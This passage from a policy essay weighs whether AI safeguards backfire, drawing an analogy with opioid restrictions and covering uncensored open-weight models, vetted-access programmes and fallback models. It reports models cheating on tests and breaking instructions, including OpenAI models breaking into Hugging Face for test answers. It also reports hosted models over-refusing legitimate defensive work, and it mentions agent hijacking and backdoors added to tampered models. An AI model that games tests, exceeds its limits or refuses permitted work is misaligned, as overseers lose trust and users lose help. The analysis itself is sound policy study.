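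These numbers are better evidence of availability than of danger. About 41% of the models in the census have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough for a laptop and far smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is in the 3-trillion-parameter class. An "uncensored" model also won't necessarily do everything it is asked. Garcia and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests.

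For cyber work, refusal training may not be the main obstacle. Unmodified versions of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro carried out the attack tasks in government tests, so someone doing security work may not need an uncensored copy of either model.

Garcia and colleagues also searched GitHub for applications built on uncensored models and found 1,643. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing software made up 16% each. The researchers classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning the developer designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware, and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, because they could have both legitimate and harmful uses.

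The researchers reported no category for harmless applications, so the 75% figure doesn't measure suspicious activity. A program that summarises a lawyer's files about a violent crime, for example, would presumably count as ambiguous. The 25% figure is a share of applications, not people. The applications averaged about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, so most of them probably have few users.

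An AI model did all the sorting, and Garcia and colleagues did not check its accuracy against human judgement. They counted entries on a website, so the same model may appear more than once. They also could not see private projects or smaller download sites. The census is good evidence that uncensored models are plentiful and will stay available, but it doesn't measure how often people use them to cause harm.

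Journalists have described both beneficial and harmful uses of uncensored models. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an AI security executive says the models can help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals, and a terrorism researcher suggests that police could use them to simulate attacks. The article also describes a person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used one to research a bombing. Because these models run on people's own computers, there is little evidence of how they are used beyond what users choose to reveal.

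### What is lost when a provider can't watch

Someone who moves from Claude to a private copy of GLM-5.2 no longer appears in Anthropic's logs, just as a patient who starts buying pills on the street no longer appears in the state's prescription monitoring database.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a provider that releases a model's weights can no longer check who its customers are, monitor their use or ban their accounts. Developers can publish filters alongside an open-weight model, but users can easily turn them off. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that even Z.ai, which released GLM-5.3 in stages, acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model once its weights were public.

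Providers also can't withdraw a faulty open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI returned everyone to the previous version. It could not have done so with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

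Monitoring can also help people who are not customers. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported what Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls the first large-scale espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely by itself. The attackers used Claude, so Anthropic could study their activity and describe it publicly, which gave other organisations a chance to prepare. Had they used a private copy of an open-weight model, investigators would have had to reconstruct the campaign from traces on the victims' machines. The case is also evidence of monitoring's limits, because the attackers made substantial progress before Anthropic stopped them.

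The public record of misuse is biased toward hosted models, because their providers publish reports about misuse and no equivalent exists for private copies. If most known AI-assisted attacks involve hosted models, that may be because providers monitor them. Nobody can currently compare how often people misuse the two kinds of model.

### What the user gains

The user gains stability as well as privacy and the freedom to adapt the model. AISI points out that a provider can't change or withdraw a model the user has already downloaded. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that restrictions such as the June suspension of Fable 5 make open-weight models more attractive.

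The user also takes over the provider's responsibilities. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* notes that an organisation running the model must control who has access, keep its own logs and test for weaknesses. Hugging Face has the staff to do this, but a small clinic might install the model, give everyone the same password and never look at a log. Its patients' records could then be less safe than with a large provider.

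### Does a legitimate user add any danger?

A legitimate user who moves to a less safe model adds very little danger to the general public. When Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to read its attacker's commands, the model's weak refusals did no harm because the company did not want to attack anyone. The monitoring it gave up would have found no abuse. The model's weights were already public, so attackers could use them whether or not Hugging Face did.

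Those attackers are a real threat. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 of computing, using fixes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet delivered to users. Until the update arrived, users could have lost passwords and files just by visiting a malicious web page. But this danger comes from the release of a capable open-weight model and from the people who misuse it, so it would be just as great if every honest security team kept using Claude.

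Legitimate users face more direct risks, such as agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2 and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 took longer to hijack than other open-weight models but less time than the American closed models. A hijacked model inside a hospital could leak records, which would harm patients who never chose the model.

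The model may also misbehave without any attacker. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, found that GLM-5.3 sometimes broke its instructions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). That is a serious fault in a tool that a security team wants to keep within agreed limits, but it isn't limited to open-weight models. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in search of test answers while OpenAI itself was running them.

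Uncensored copies also carry a risk of tampering. A model may pass through several strangers' hands before a user downloads it, and Casper and colleagues warn that any of these people could add harmful behaviour, including a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. As with a fake oxycodone tablet, the user may be unable to tell what is inside. The comparison is limited, because nobody has shown that such tampering is common, and users can avoid most of the risk by downloading the original model from its developer.

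A biologist who removes a model's refusals for legitimate work can still add to the danger for others by uploading the result, because anyone can then download it. A copy kept on one computer adds nothing to the public supply. In the census, 61% of the people who produced uncensored models had published only one, and some of them may have had equally legitimate purposes. One more copy makes little difference when thousands are available, unless it is the first uncensored version of a much more capable model.

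Legitimate demand might also increase the supply of uncensored models. Garcia and colleagues found that the largest repackager takes public requests and has about 3,000 discussions on its request page. If over-refusal sends more honest users to look for uncensored models, repackagers may produce more of them in easier-to-use formats, which attackers can use too. Powell and Pacula proposed a similar mechanism for heroin, in which new buyers changed the market for everyone. For AI this is only a possibility, because the census doesn't record who made the requests or why.

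## When does a restriction cause more harm than it prevents?

A restriction backfires when the harm from people who switch to a substitute, plus the losses of people who go without, exceeds the harm the original product was causing. For opioids, researchers know enough to roughly estimate these harms and losses, and the result varies by policy. For AI, nobody has the most important numbers. Even with them, a single average would be misleading, because the same refusal might delay a hospital engineer by a week, permanently deter a bored teenager and barely slow down a spy agency.

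### Adding up the harm

Suppose a restriction cuts a group of people off from a product that was causing an average harm of h_R per person. A share s of the group switches to a substitute, with an average harm of h_S per switcher. A share u goes without something they needed, at a loss of v each. Everyone else stops and loses nothing. For each person who loses access, then:

change in harm = s × h_S + u × v − h_R

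If the result is positive, the restriction has done more harm than it prevented.

Suppose the original product causes one unit of harm (h_R = 1) and the substitute causes four (h_S = 4). Suppose also that 30% of people go without and lose half a unit each (u = 0.3, v = 0.5). If 15% of people switch, the change is 0.6 + 0.15 − 1 = −0.25, so harm falls by a quarter. If 25% switch, the change is 1 + 0.15 − 1 = +0.15, so harm rises. The two effects balance when about 21% switch. A restriction can therefore increase harm even when three-quarters of the people it affects don't switch, and a modest error in estimating the switching share can change whether the restriction appears to reduce harm or increase it.

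The drug policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter proposed a related formula, which appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001). It multiplies the harmfulness of each use by the intensity of use per person and by the number of users. Intensity matters for h_S because people may use more or less of the substitute than they did of the original, depending partly on price. According to the economist Mulligan, a given sum bought five times as much prescription opioid as heroin in 1992, adjusted for strength, but only a third as much in 2017. Someone on a fixed budget who switched from prescription opioids to heroin would have had to cut their use to a fifth in 1992, but could have tripled it in 2017.

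The formula also needs a common unit for deaths, pain and lost work. Pitt and colleagues used quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of severe pain counts as less than a year of good health. The Hospitalist reports that, by this measure, limits on opioid supply did short-term harm through both inadequate pain control and heroin use. How much a year in pain should count is a value judgement, and anyone who counts only deaths in effect sets v to zero.

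The sum covers only people who already have access. It leaves out people the restriction keeps from ever becoming addicted, and preventing those addictions is the main long-run benefit of limiting opioids. It also leaves out existing users of the substitute, who may be harmed if new demand changes what dealers sell.

### Opioid policies on both sides of zero

Estimates by Evans and colleagues imply that heroin is a little over three times as deadly per user as recreational use of pain medicine. A restriction would then cause more deaths than it prevents if more than 30% of the people who lose access switch to heroin. The Cato Institute's tenfold difference in risk would lower that threshold to 10%. Cicero and Ellis's figure for switching among people in drug treatment, about 23%, falls between the two. At that rate, a restriction could reduce or increase deaths, depending on whose estimate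 of heroin's danger is right. It is therefore not surprising that Alpert and colleagues found a clear rise in heroin deaths after the OxyContin change but no clear change in total deaths.

Prescription monitoring seems to have had almost no net effect on the harm from opioid use. *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic* finds that doctors under monitoring prescribed opioids to fewer patients, but didn't change the dose or duration for the patients they kept. Some long-term users who lost access got prescriptions from doctors in other states, and some turned to heroin. The rise in heroin overdoses offset the fall in hospital stays and deaths from prescription opioids. If the deaths roughly cancel out, any untreated pain caused by the policy means it did more harm than it prevented.

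Action against reckless suppliers worked much better. Donahoe, a researcher at the University of Pittsburgh, compared counties by when and how heavily the authorities acted between 2006 and 2014 to shut down prescribers, pharmacies and distributors that had supplied opioids inappropriately. He found large falls in both opioid supply and death rates.

Under the formula, closing these suppliers might work better than monitoring every doctor because their customers probably included many people who were misusing opioids and relatively few who needed them for pain, so h_R was high and u was low. h_S was also lower than it would be today because most of the period came before fentanyl spread.

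In 2017 the US National Academies recommended that the FDA consider the wider effects of its opioid decisions, according to *Applied behavioral and decision sciences*.

### Why AI needs three sums

Legitimate users of an AI model cause almost no harm with it, so h_R is close to zero for them. Restricting their access therefore prevents almost no harm, and the formula can only give roughly zero or a net harm.

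Casual misusers will do harm if a chatbot makes it easy, but they won't go to much trouble. Few of them switch to an alternative, so a restriction prevents most of the harm they would have done. Most people would not count these misusers' disappointment as a loss.

Nearly all determined adversaries, such as state agencies or organised criminal groups, will find another tool. For them s is close to 1, so the effect of a restriction depends on whether the substitute makes them more or less dangerous than the original did.

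The table applies the formula to 1,000 refused users, using only invented numbers. It assumes that the 20% of legitimate users who go without lose half a unit each, and that those who switch do no harm.

| Group | People | h_R | s | h_S | Change per person | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users | 900 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | +0.1 | +90 |
| Casual misusers | 90 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.9 | −81 |
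| Determined adversaries | 10 | 10 | 1 | 8 | −2 | −20 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | | | | | −11 |

Here the restriction does slightly more good than harm. Now suppose open-weight models improve until the adversaries' substitute is as good as the original, which raises their h_S from 8 to 10. The restriction no longer prevents any of their harm, and the total becomes +9, so the same policy now does more harm than good. But if the provider then halved the share of legitimate users who go without, the total would fall to −36.

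Refusing a request may do little to stop a determined adversary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that officials had launched the campaign anyway. The wider operation had at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, and it ran AI models on its own machines. According to CyberScoop, the group probably used a different model to prepare the campaign.

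We can't tell whether the refusal made the campaign slower or less effective. OpenAI knew about the campaign only because the user kept returning to a hosted model for editing. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, predicted that malicious groups would run their models locally within a year and that "we won't have this kind of visibility". The prediction was too pessimistic about this user, who was still pasting status reports into ChatGPT, but right about the rest of the operation.

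Averages are also less reliable for AI than for opioids. Overdose deaths are numerous enough for researchers to estimate a typical user's risk. The worst AI misuse would be rare but enormously harmful, so a handful of people could affect the total more than everyone else combined. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, an essay written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, estimates that releasing open-weight models that could substantially help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, mostly by slightly raising the chance of a pandemic like COVID-19.

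That estimate is very uncertain. The essay puts the added chance at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year and COVID's death toll at about 30 million, but 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000. The essay's expected toll is more than three times that, which implies a chance above 0.3%. The essay still concludes that releasing such models is probably worthwhile, because outside researchers could use them to reduce the risk of humans losing control of more powerful AI. Someone less worried about that risk could accept the same estimate of deaths and reach the opposite conclusion.

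With determined adversaries, the risk from a model depends on how much it adds to what they could do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) call this marginal risk in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue for comparing an open model with closed models and older technology such as web search. They reviewed seven kinds of misuse and found that earlier studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk in most cases. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

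### Who finds a substitute first?

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a company that already has a dual-use AI system and must decide whether to release its weights. If the company doesn't release them, sophisticated adversaries and defenders both look for a substitute. Adversaries can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through a middleman or use a foreign model. Some of those routes are illegal, so a hospital's security team can't use them.

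Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate. The adversaries' rate is λ_S and the defenders' rate is λ_D, both per year. A constant rate means that the chance of success next month is the same however long the search has already lasted, and that the average wait is 1/λ years. A discount rate, ρ, makes early access count for more than late access. Someone who finds a substitute after T years then has discounted access worth e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all possible waits gives:

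discounted access = λ / (ρ × (λ + ρ))

This quantity always rises with λ. Restriction therefore leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster (λ_S > λ_D).

For illustration, Commey sets λ_S at 0.95 and λ_D at 0.70, so the average wait is about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 73% of the access that an immediate release of the weights would have given them, and defenders get 67%. Even if these assumed rates were right, the adversaries' advantage would be fairly small.

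The result depends on strong simplifications. Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but when a Chinese company publishes a powerful model, both can download it on the same day. Commey also treats access as all or nothing, so the analysis can't represent an attacker who makes do with software that is six months behind.

Adversaries with money will probably still be faster in many cases. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that power large AI models. A state agency can get those, but a small hospital could download the weights and have nothing to run them on.

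### Why faster adversaries don't justify release

Commey argues that even if restriction favours adversaries, it does not follow that companies should publish their models, mainly because publishing would help casual misusers. Under the illustrative rates, an adversary has a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, and a defender has a 50% chance. Releasing the weights raises both to 100%, a gain of 39 percentage points for the adversary and 50 for the defender. But a casual misuser who would never have looked for a substitute gains almost the full 100 points.

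A capability may also be worth more to adversaries than to defenders. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but get five times as much use out of the model. Releasing the model then raises the adversaries' expected capability after a year by 0.68 and the defenders' by only 0.61, even though it was the defenders whom restriction had held back.

Commey ranks four policies by adding the benefits of wider access, the harm from casual misuse and the lasting harm from publishing something that nobody can withdraw. The comparison covers 2,048 combinations of assumed values.

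| Policy | Share of combinations in which it does best |
|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards that users can remove | 43.6% |
| Early access for selected defenders, then open weights | 31.3% |
| Permanently controlled access | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend heavily on the ranges Commey chose and are not probabilities. Controlled access does best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide. The amount of casual misuse matters more than the speed of adversaries. Controlled access does best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse and 38.2% in the highest quarter. Moving from the slowest adversaries to the fastest only lowers its share from 25.3% to 12.9%.

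A head start helps defenders only if they can use it in time. In another of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to turn access into working protection, while adversaries find a substitute in three months. A year of exclusive access then has only an 11% chance of producing protection before the adversaries catch up.

Restricting a model does not hinder an adversary who already has an equally good one, but it may keep defenders from using it. Even then, releasing the model is worthwhile only if the benefits to defenders and other users outweigh the additional casual misuse and the lasting harm.

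Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work and how long it takes to get an exception. Without those measurements, people can use the model to clarify an argument about release but not to settle it.

The analysis is also about publishing model weights, while most complaints about over-refusal are about hosted models. A company can answer more of a security engineer's questions without releasing its weights. It can still monitor use and reverse the decision the next day, whereas a release can't be undone. Refusing less is therefore easier to justify than releasing weights, and an argument against open weights doesn't automatically justify a strict filter.

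### How far does the opioid comparison hold?

The case for expecting AI restrictions to backfire borrows a lot from opioids, so it matters which parts of the comparison survive.

Dependence makes opioid users more likely to switch to another source, and a refusal from Claude doesn't cause withdrawal. But switching is much easier for AI users. Buying heroin means finding a dealer and risking arrest, while a programmer can legally paste the same question into another model in under a minute. So we can't use the share of opioid users who switch to predict the share of AI users who will, or even to say which is higher.

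Heroin mostly harms the person who takes it, although the Institute of Medicine also counts the harm to children, partners, crime victims and taxpayers. AI misuse mostly harms strangers. A fall in total harm can hide a shift of harm from one group to another, as happened with air bags. One study cited by the Institute found that air bags cut road deaths by 14% to 26%, but that deaths among pedestrians and other people outside the car rose. Strict AI safeguards may protect the public while harming a much smaller group of security staff and biologists. Some of that harm also reaches third parties, since a hospital that can't investigate an attack puts its patients' records at risk.

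The comparison between opioids and AI is weakest on how strong the substitute is relative to the original. Heroin and fentanyl are deadlier than the pills they replaced, whereas open-weight models are several months behind the best hosted models, though their use is less closely monitored. An attacker's switch to an open-weight model could therefore raise or lower h_S, depending on whether the hosted provider would have noticed the attack, while a defender who switches to a weaker model gets a less capable tool.

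The capability gap also makes the benefit of an AI restriction temporary. If open-weight models match a hosted model within seven months, restricting the hosted model delays an attacker by at most about seven months. That could be long enough to fix the flaws the attacker would have used. As long as hosted models keep improving, the restriction can keep delaying access to the newest capabilities, but it can't keep any particular capability out of reach for long.

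Drugs and model weights also differ in how they spread. Somebody has to make, smuggle and sell every dose of fentanyl, so shutting down a supplier removes doses from the market, at least for a while. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and Kapoor and colleagues note that people can keep sharing the weights directly after the developer objects. Successful action against pill mills is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if a government took down a site that hosts uncensored models. Running a large model still takes expensive hardware, which gives governments and cloud companies some control over who can use it at scale.

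Displaced users may also help the substitute's market grow, as probably happened when new heroin buyers enlarged the market into which fentanyl spread. With AI, this depends on how they run the substitute model. A team that runs GLM-5.2 on its own machines pays Z.ai nothing and sends it no data. Kapoor and colleagues point out that open developers generally lack the user feedback and interaction logs that closed developers use to improve their models. But a team that pays for Z.ai's hosted service gives the company money and potentially useful data. Nobody has measured how much this helps Z.ai, so this part of the comparison is plausible but unproven.

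### Does restriction move risk out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) makes the broadest version of the substitution argument. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access "without governed alternatives" may move risk rather than reduce it. People who lose access may use AI through informal channels, become more dependent on foreign cloud companies, or turn to providers outside Western regulation. Activity that could have been audited then moves to places where almost nobody can audit it.

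Gomes writes mainly about limits on open-weight models, which many countries rely on because they can't afford to train their own. The case where a hosted model's refusal sends someone to an open-weight model is almost the reverse, but the same mechanism would apply if enough users switched.

The evidence that restricting access to AI causes more harm than it prevents is indirect. Gomes cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's AI chips in about seven months, despite export controls. DeepSeek also built its R1 model while those controls were in force. Both examples show that determined organisations get round restrictions, but they don't show what share of buyers did so or whether the total risk rose. Smuggled chips may also have cost more and arrived later than legal ones would have.

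Gomes also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools they had prohibited. This is good evidence that a ban doesn't end demand. But the figure counts organisations, not employees, so a large firm could be included because it suspected one person. Many public AI tools are also hosted services, where the provider can still monitor use that escapes the employer's oversight.

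Gomes's condition about alternatives is the most useful part of the argument. Gomes expects that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more people within reach of oversight, though not people trying to avoid it. Opioid policy offers some support, since restrictions seem to do less damage where people can get addiction treatment. If this is right, a restriction's effect depends as much on what alternatives people have as on how strict it is.

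### Friction still stops casual misuse

The main reply to Gomes is that a restriction can be easy to evade and still prevent a lot of harm, because many people won't bother to evade it. Gomes accepts this reasoning elsewhere, defending a proposal to build safety checks into AI chips on the grounds that door locks are worth having even though they don't prevent every burglary. A refusal is likewise worth having even if a skilled user can get round it.

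The clearest evidence that convenience matters comes from Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. At the end of December 2025, people began asking Grok's account on the social network X to undress real women in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk drew attention to the feature and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. It conservatively estimates that 1.8 million of these were sexualised images of women.

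Tools for making such images already existed, so Grok gave determined abusers little they couldn't find elsewhere, but it made the images easier to create. Users could publicly request a picture on a site they already used and get one back. By comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

X limited image creation to paying users on 8 January, which greatly reduced the number of images, and later blocked requests for real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by mid-January. But Grok's own app and website could still produce more explicit images in private. Some users may have moved there, and others may have lost interest as the craze faded, so we can't tell how many stopped because misuse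 became harder. The earlier rise is stronger evidence, because it shows that many people will misuse a tool once doing so becomes easy.

Friction could also reduce much more dangerous misuse. The essay on biological weapons suggests that removing virology data from an open-weight model's training might cut the risk by a factor of two or three, even though an attacker could train the model on that data later. That estimate is a guess, but it makes sense if some attackers are easily discouraged.

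Friction tends to work least well on the people who pose the greatest risk. Research cited by the Institute of Medicine suggests that unsafe drivers may be the least likely to start wearing seat belts when the law requires it. Commey similarly assumes that sophisticated adversaries remove an open-weight AI model's safeguards, while some casual misusers are deterred. If so, whether the safeguards are worth having depends mainly on how much casual misuse they deter and how much legitimate defensive work they obstruct.

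For illustration, Commey assumes that safeguards deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce the value of defenders' work by 13%. Nobody has measured either figure. In the student competition, models refused perhaps a third of requests for help making systems harder to attack. If refusals on that scale reduce the value of defenders' work by much more than 13%, the safeguards would have to deter correspondingly more casual misuse to be worthwhile.

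## Which forms of restriction keep legitimate users served?

Identity checks now let many security professionals use strong hosted models for work that the same models refuse to do for the public. These checks are most useful to people at established organisations that apply before they need help. Openly switching users to a weaker model does more for everyone else because it requires no application, but it helps only if the weaker model will answer. Providers have not published figures on how many legitimate users still go without help.

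### The argument after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, Hugging Face revealed that hosted models had refused to help it investigate an attack, which gave critics of AI safeguards a strong example. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, argued that American companies had no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. "The guardrails actually impaired defensive security," he wrote, as quoted in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026).

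Sacks's rule would change less than it seems to, because companies could follow it and still restrict the writing of exploits, at least until open-weight models caught up. Under the rule, hosted models should read attack logs, since GLM-5.2 was good at that. But Kimi K3, a stronger Chinese model, never achieved arbitrary code execution in the British and American institutes' tests, while the leading American models achieved it on about half of the flaws. The rule also doesn't account for casual misusers, who might never bother to set up a Chinese model.

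Clement Delangue of Hugging Face was more concerned with who controls the tools. He told Forlini that during an attack, a security team can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code or that flag its account, whereas open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue's business depends on open models, but his point stands, because even a provider that never refused a legitimate request could still close an account or lose permission to serve a country.

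In *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, Andrew Ng accepts that models should refuse to give detailed directions for hurting people or to help with clearly criminal acts. Beyond that, he would rather emphasize responsible use, comparing a model to a hammer, which its manufacturer can do little to make safe. The comparison suits an open-weight model better than a hosted one, because a company hosting a model can monitor how customers use it. Ng also accuses some people working on AI safety of stoking fear so that regulation will hold back their competitors.

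Others wanted to keep the safeguards but change who faces them. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, wanted companies to replace "a one-size-fits-all refusal layer" with controls on who gets which capabilities, according to AsiaOne. OpenAI and Anthropic had already started to do this.

### Vetted access for security work

Anthropic needs such a scheme because the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work", as its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges. Its vetted access has had three tiers since October 2026. The table shows the rules as of early December, taken from its *Cyber Verification Program*.

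| Tier | Main work covered | Who can apply | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised attacks on computer systems, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None |

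Hugging Face's investigation would fall under the lowest tier. In October, the target wait was seven business days for any application, so it has since become shorter for defenders and longer for people who attack systems with permission. Even two days is a long time in an emergency, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted only four days. A security team therefore has to apply in advance, just as it would have to with installing an open-weight model.

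Some applicants have waited only hours for approval. In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, Van de Meer (2026) describes a coding session in September when a filter stopped Claude Opus 5.5 and an older model took over. Van de Meer applied and gained access the same day. But the programme did not cover Opus 5.5 until Anthropic added it on 6 October, so approval could not restore that model at the time. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that Claude blocked a researcher one morning in May and Anthropic approved the researcher that afternoon. These accounts may not be typical, because people who gave up halfway through the form are less likely to write about it.

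Approval places burdens on legitimate users. Individuals need a paid plan and government photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Users must confirm their logins with a second method and, at least every seven days, replace the keys that connect their software to Claude. Anthropic also keeps their data by default so that it can look for misuse, which would deter a company that wants to keep its attack logs in-house. Approved users still run into some refusals, as Anthropic warns them.

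In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, formerly Trusted Access for Cyber, the Blue tier reduces refusals for defensive work, while the Red tier covers authorised attacks and adds models specialised for security. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says they must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that proves who is logging in.

According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both released in November, keep their standard safeguards for Blue users. An independent researcher who passes every check therefore gets fewer refusals only from older models, such as GPT-6 Sol.

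By September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). The announcement doesn't give the number of applicants, so we can't tell whether OpenAI approved nearly all of them or a small minority.

### Biologists need an institution behind them

OpenAI concedes in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. It offers these researchers vetted access, but only through organisations.

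Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, an organisation that wants fewer restrictions on the company's main models must prove its identity and show that the research fits its mission. It must also put someone in charge of watching for misuse by its staff, report any suspected misuse within 24 hours and, in most cases, cover claims that arise if it breaks the terms. A university with a legal department could meet these conditions more easily than a three-person start-up.

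OpenAI also has a family of life sciences models, GPT-Rosalind, which it opened to eligible organisations worldwide in June 2026 (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). Access is easier for labs at US universities, because only they can apply through an academic plan (OpenAI, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*). A Nigerian university lab working on a Lassa vaccine would instead need its university to have, or sign, a business agreement with OpenAI.

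Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program likewise serves organisations that do their own research. The company has been more flexible with some small projects, telling applicants for its rare disease grants that it might exempt those likely to trigger its biology filters. Exempting a single described project seems to suit a small lab, but someone at the company has to read each proposal.

### Who is left out

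Some providers offer special access for defensive research, but access for research on attacks is much harder to get, according to Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student cited by Hall in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*. Foerster described open models as another option. Researchers who study attacks may therefore be especially likely to switch to them, although their work can reveal weaknesses before criminals exploit them.

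Small security firms can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier without a recognised accreditation if they have been registered as a business for at least a year, have two testers with offensive security certificates and can show evidence of recent work. A new firm with only one tester would not qualify, even if that tester was very good. Firms must also carry out background checks and use only devices they control.

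The rules also affect these firms' customers. A clinic with no security staff might hire an outside firm to investigate an attack. Anthropic's standard approval covers only a firm's own systems, so the firm needs separate permission to use the model for clients. Anthropic aims to decide on that permission in about a week. Even if it approves the firm, the clinic's own staff can't query the model. OpenAI also limits ordinary Daybreak access to internal use and directs firms that serve customers to a partner programme.

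Applicants need a paid subscription, acceptable identity documents and sometimes extra equipment, all of which cost more relative to income in poorer countries. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and whether somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. This might count against an honest researcher living under an authoritarian government. The eligibility rules don't show how many people the companies have turned away for such reasons.

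Subsidies may help, but they have mostly started in rich countries. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access and support for organisations such as water companies, local governments and community banks, beginning in the United States. It planned to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks.

Another approach is to give small teams the results of a powerful model without giving them the model. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering free security scans to open-source projects. The volunteers who maintain a project can learn about its flaws without qualifying for Red Team access, and an attacker can't use the scanner on a bank's systems. But maintainers who need an urgent answer during a break-in can't get it from a regular scan.

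### Sending the request to a weaker model

A fallback immediately gives a user whose request was blocked a response from a weaker model. When a filter stops Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, Claude reruns a biology request on Opus 5 or an offensive security request on Opus 4.8, then labels the answer with the model's name. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. People who use Claude through their own software get no fallback unless they have set one up.

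Users still switch to another model, but one that the provider continues to monitor. This is like offering methadone to someone who has lost their supply of pills, which is better than leaving them to find a dealer.

When Fable 5 launched, fallbacks were rare overall but common in the restricted fields. Anthropic put them at under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. The testing company Artificial Analysis saw them on about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions. Vals AI, another tester, reported that Fable 5 refused almost all of its biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. Anthropic relaxed the biology filter two months later, so biology refusals are probably less common now.

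The filters check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can trigger one without typing anything suspicious. This is a particular problem for people investigating a cyberattack, because their files are full of the attacker's commands. Anthropic also charges users for biology requests that it blocks before the model produces any output, and says that charging for them helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

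A fallback keeps users from leaving only if the second model will do the work and does it better than the alternatives. Hugging Face says Opus had refused its requests too. The second condition is also getting harder to meet. In July, Opus 4.8 was probably at least as good at security work as GLM-5.2, which had roughly matched the older Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5, the vetted-access version of Fable 5. A security team with enough hardware can now download a model that is probably stronger than Anthropic's fallback.

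### Withholding only the dangerous detail

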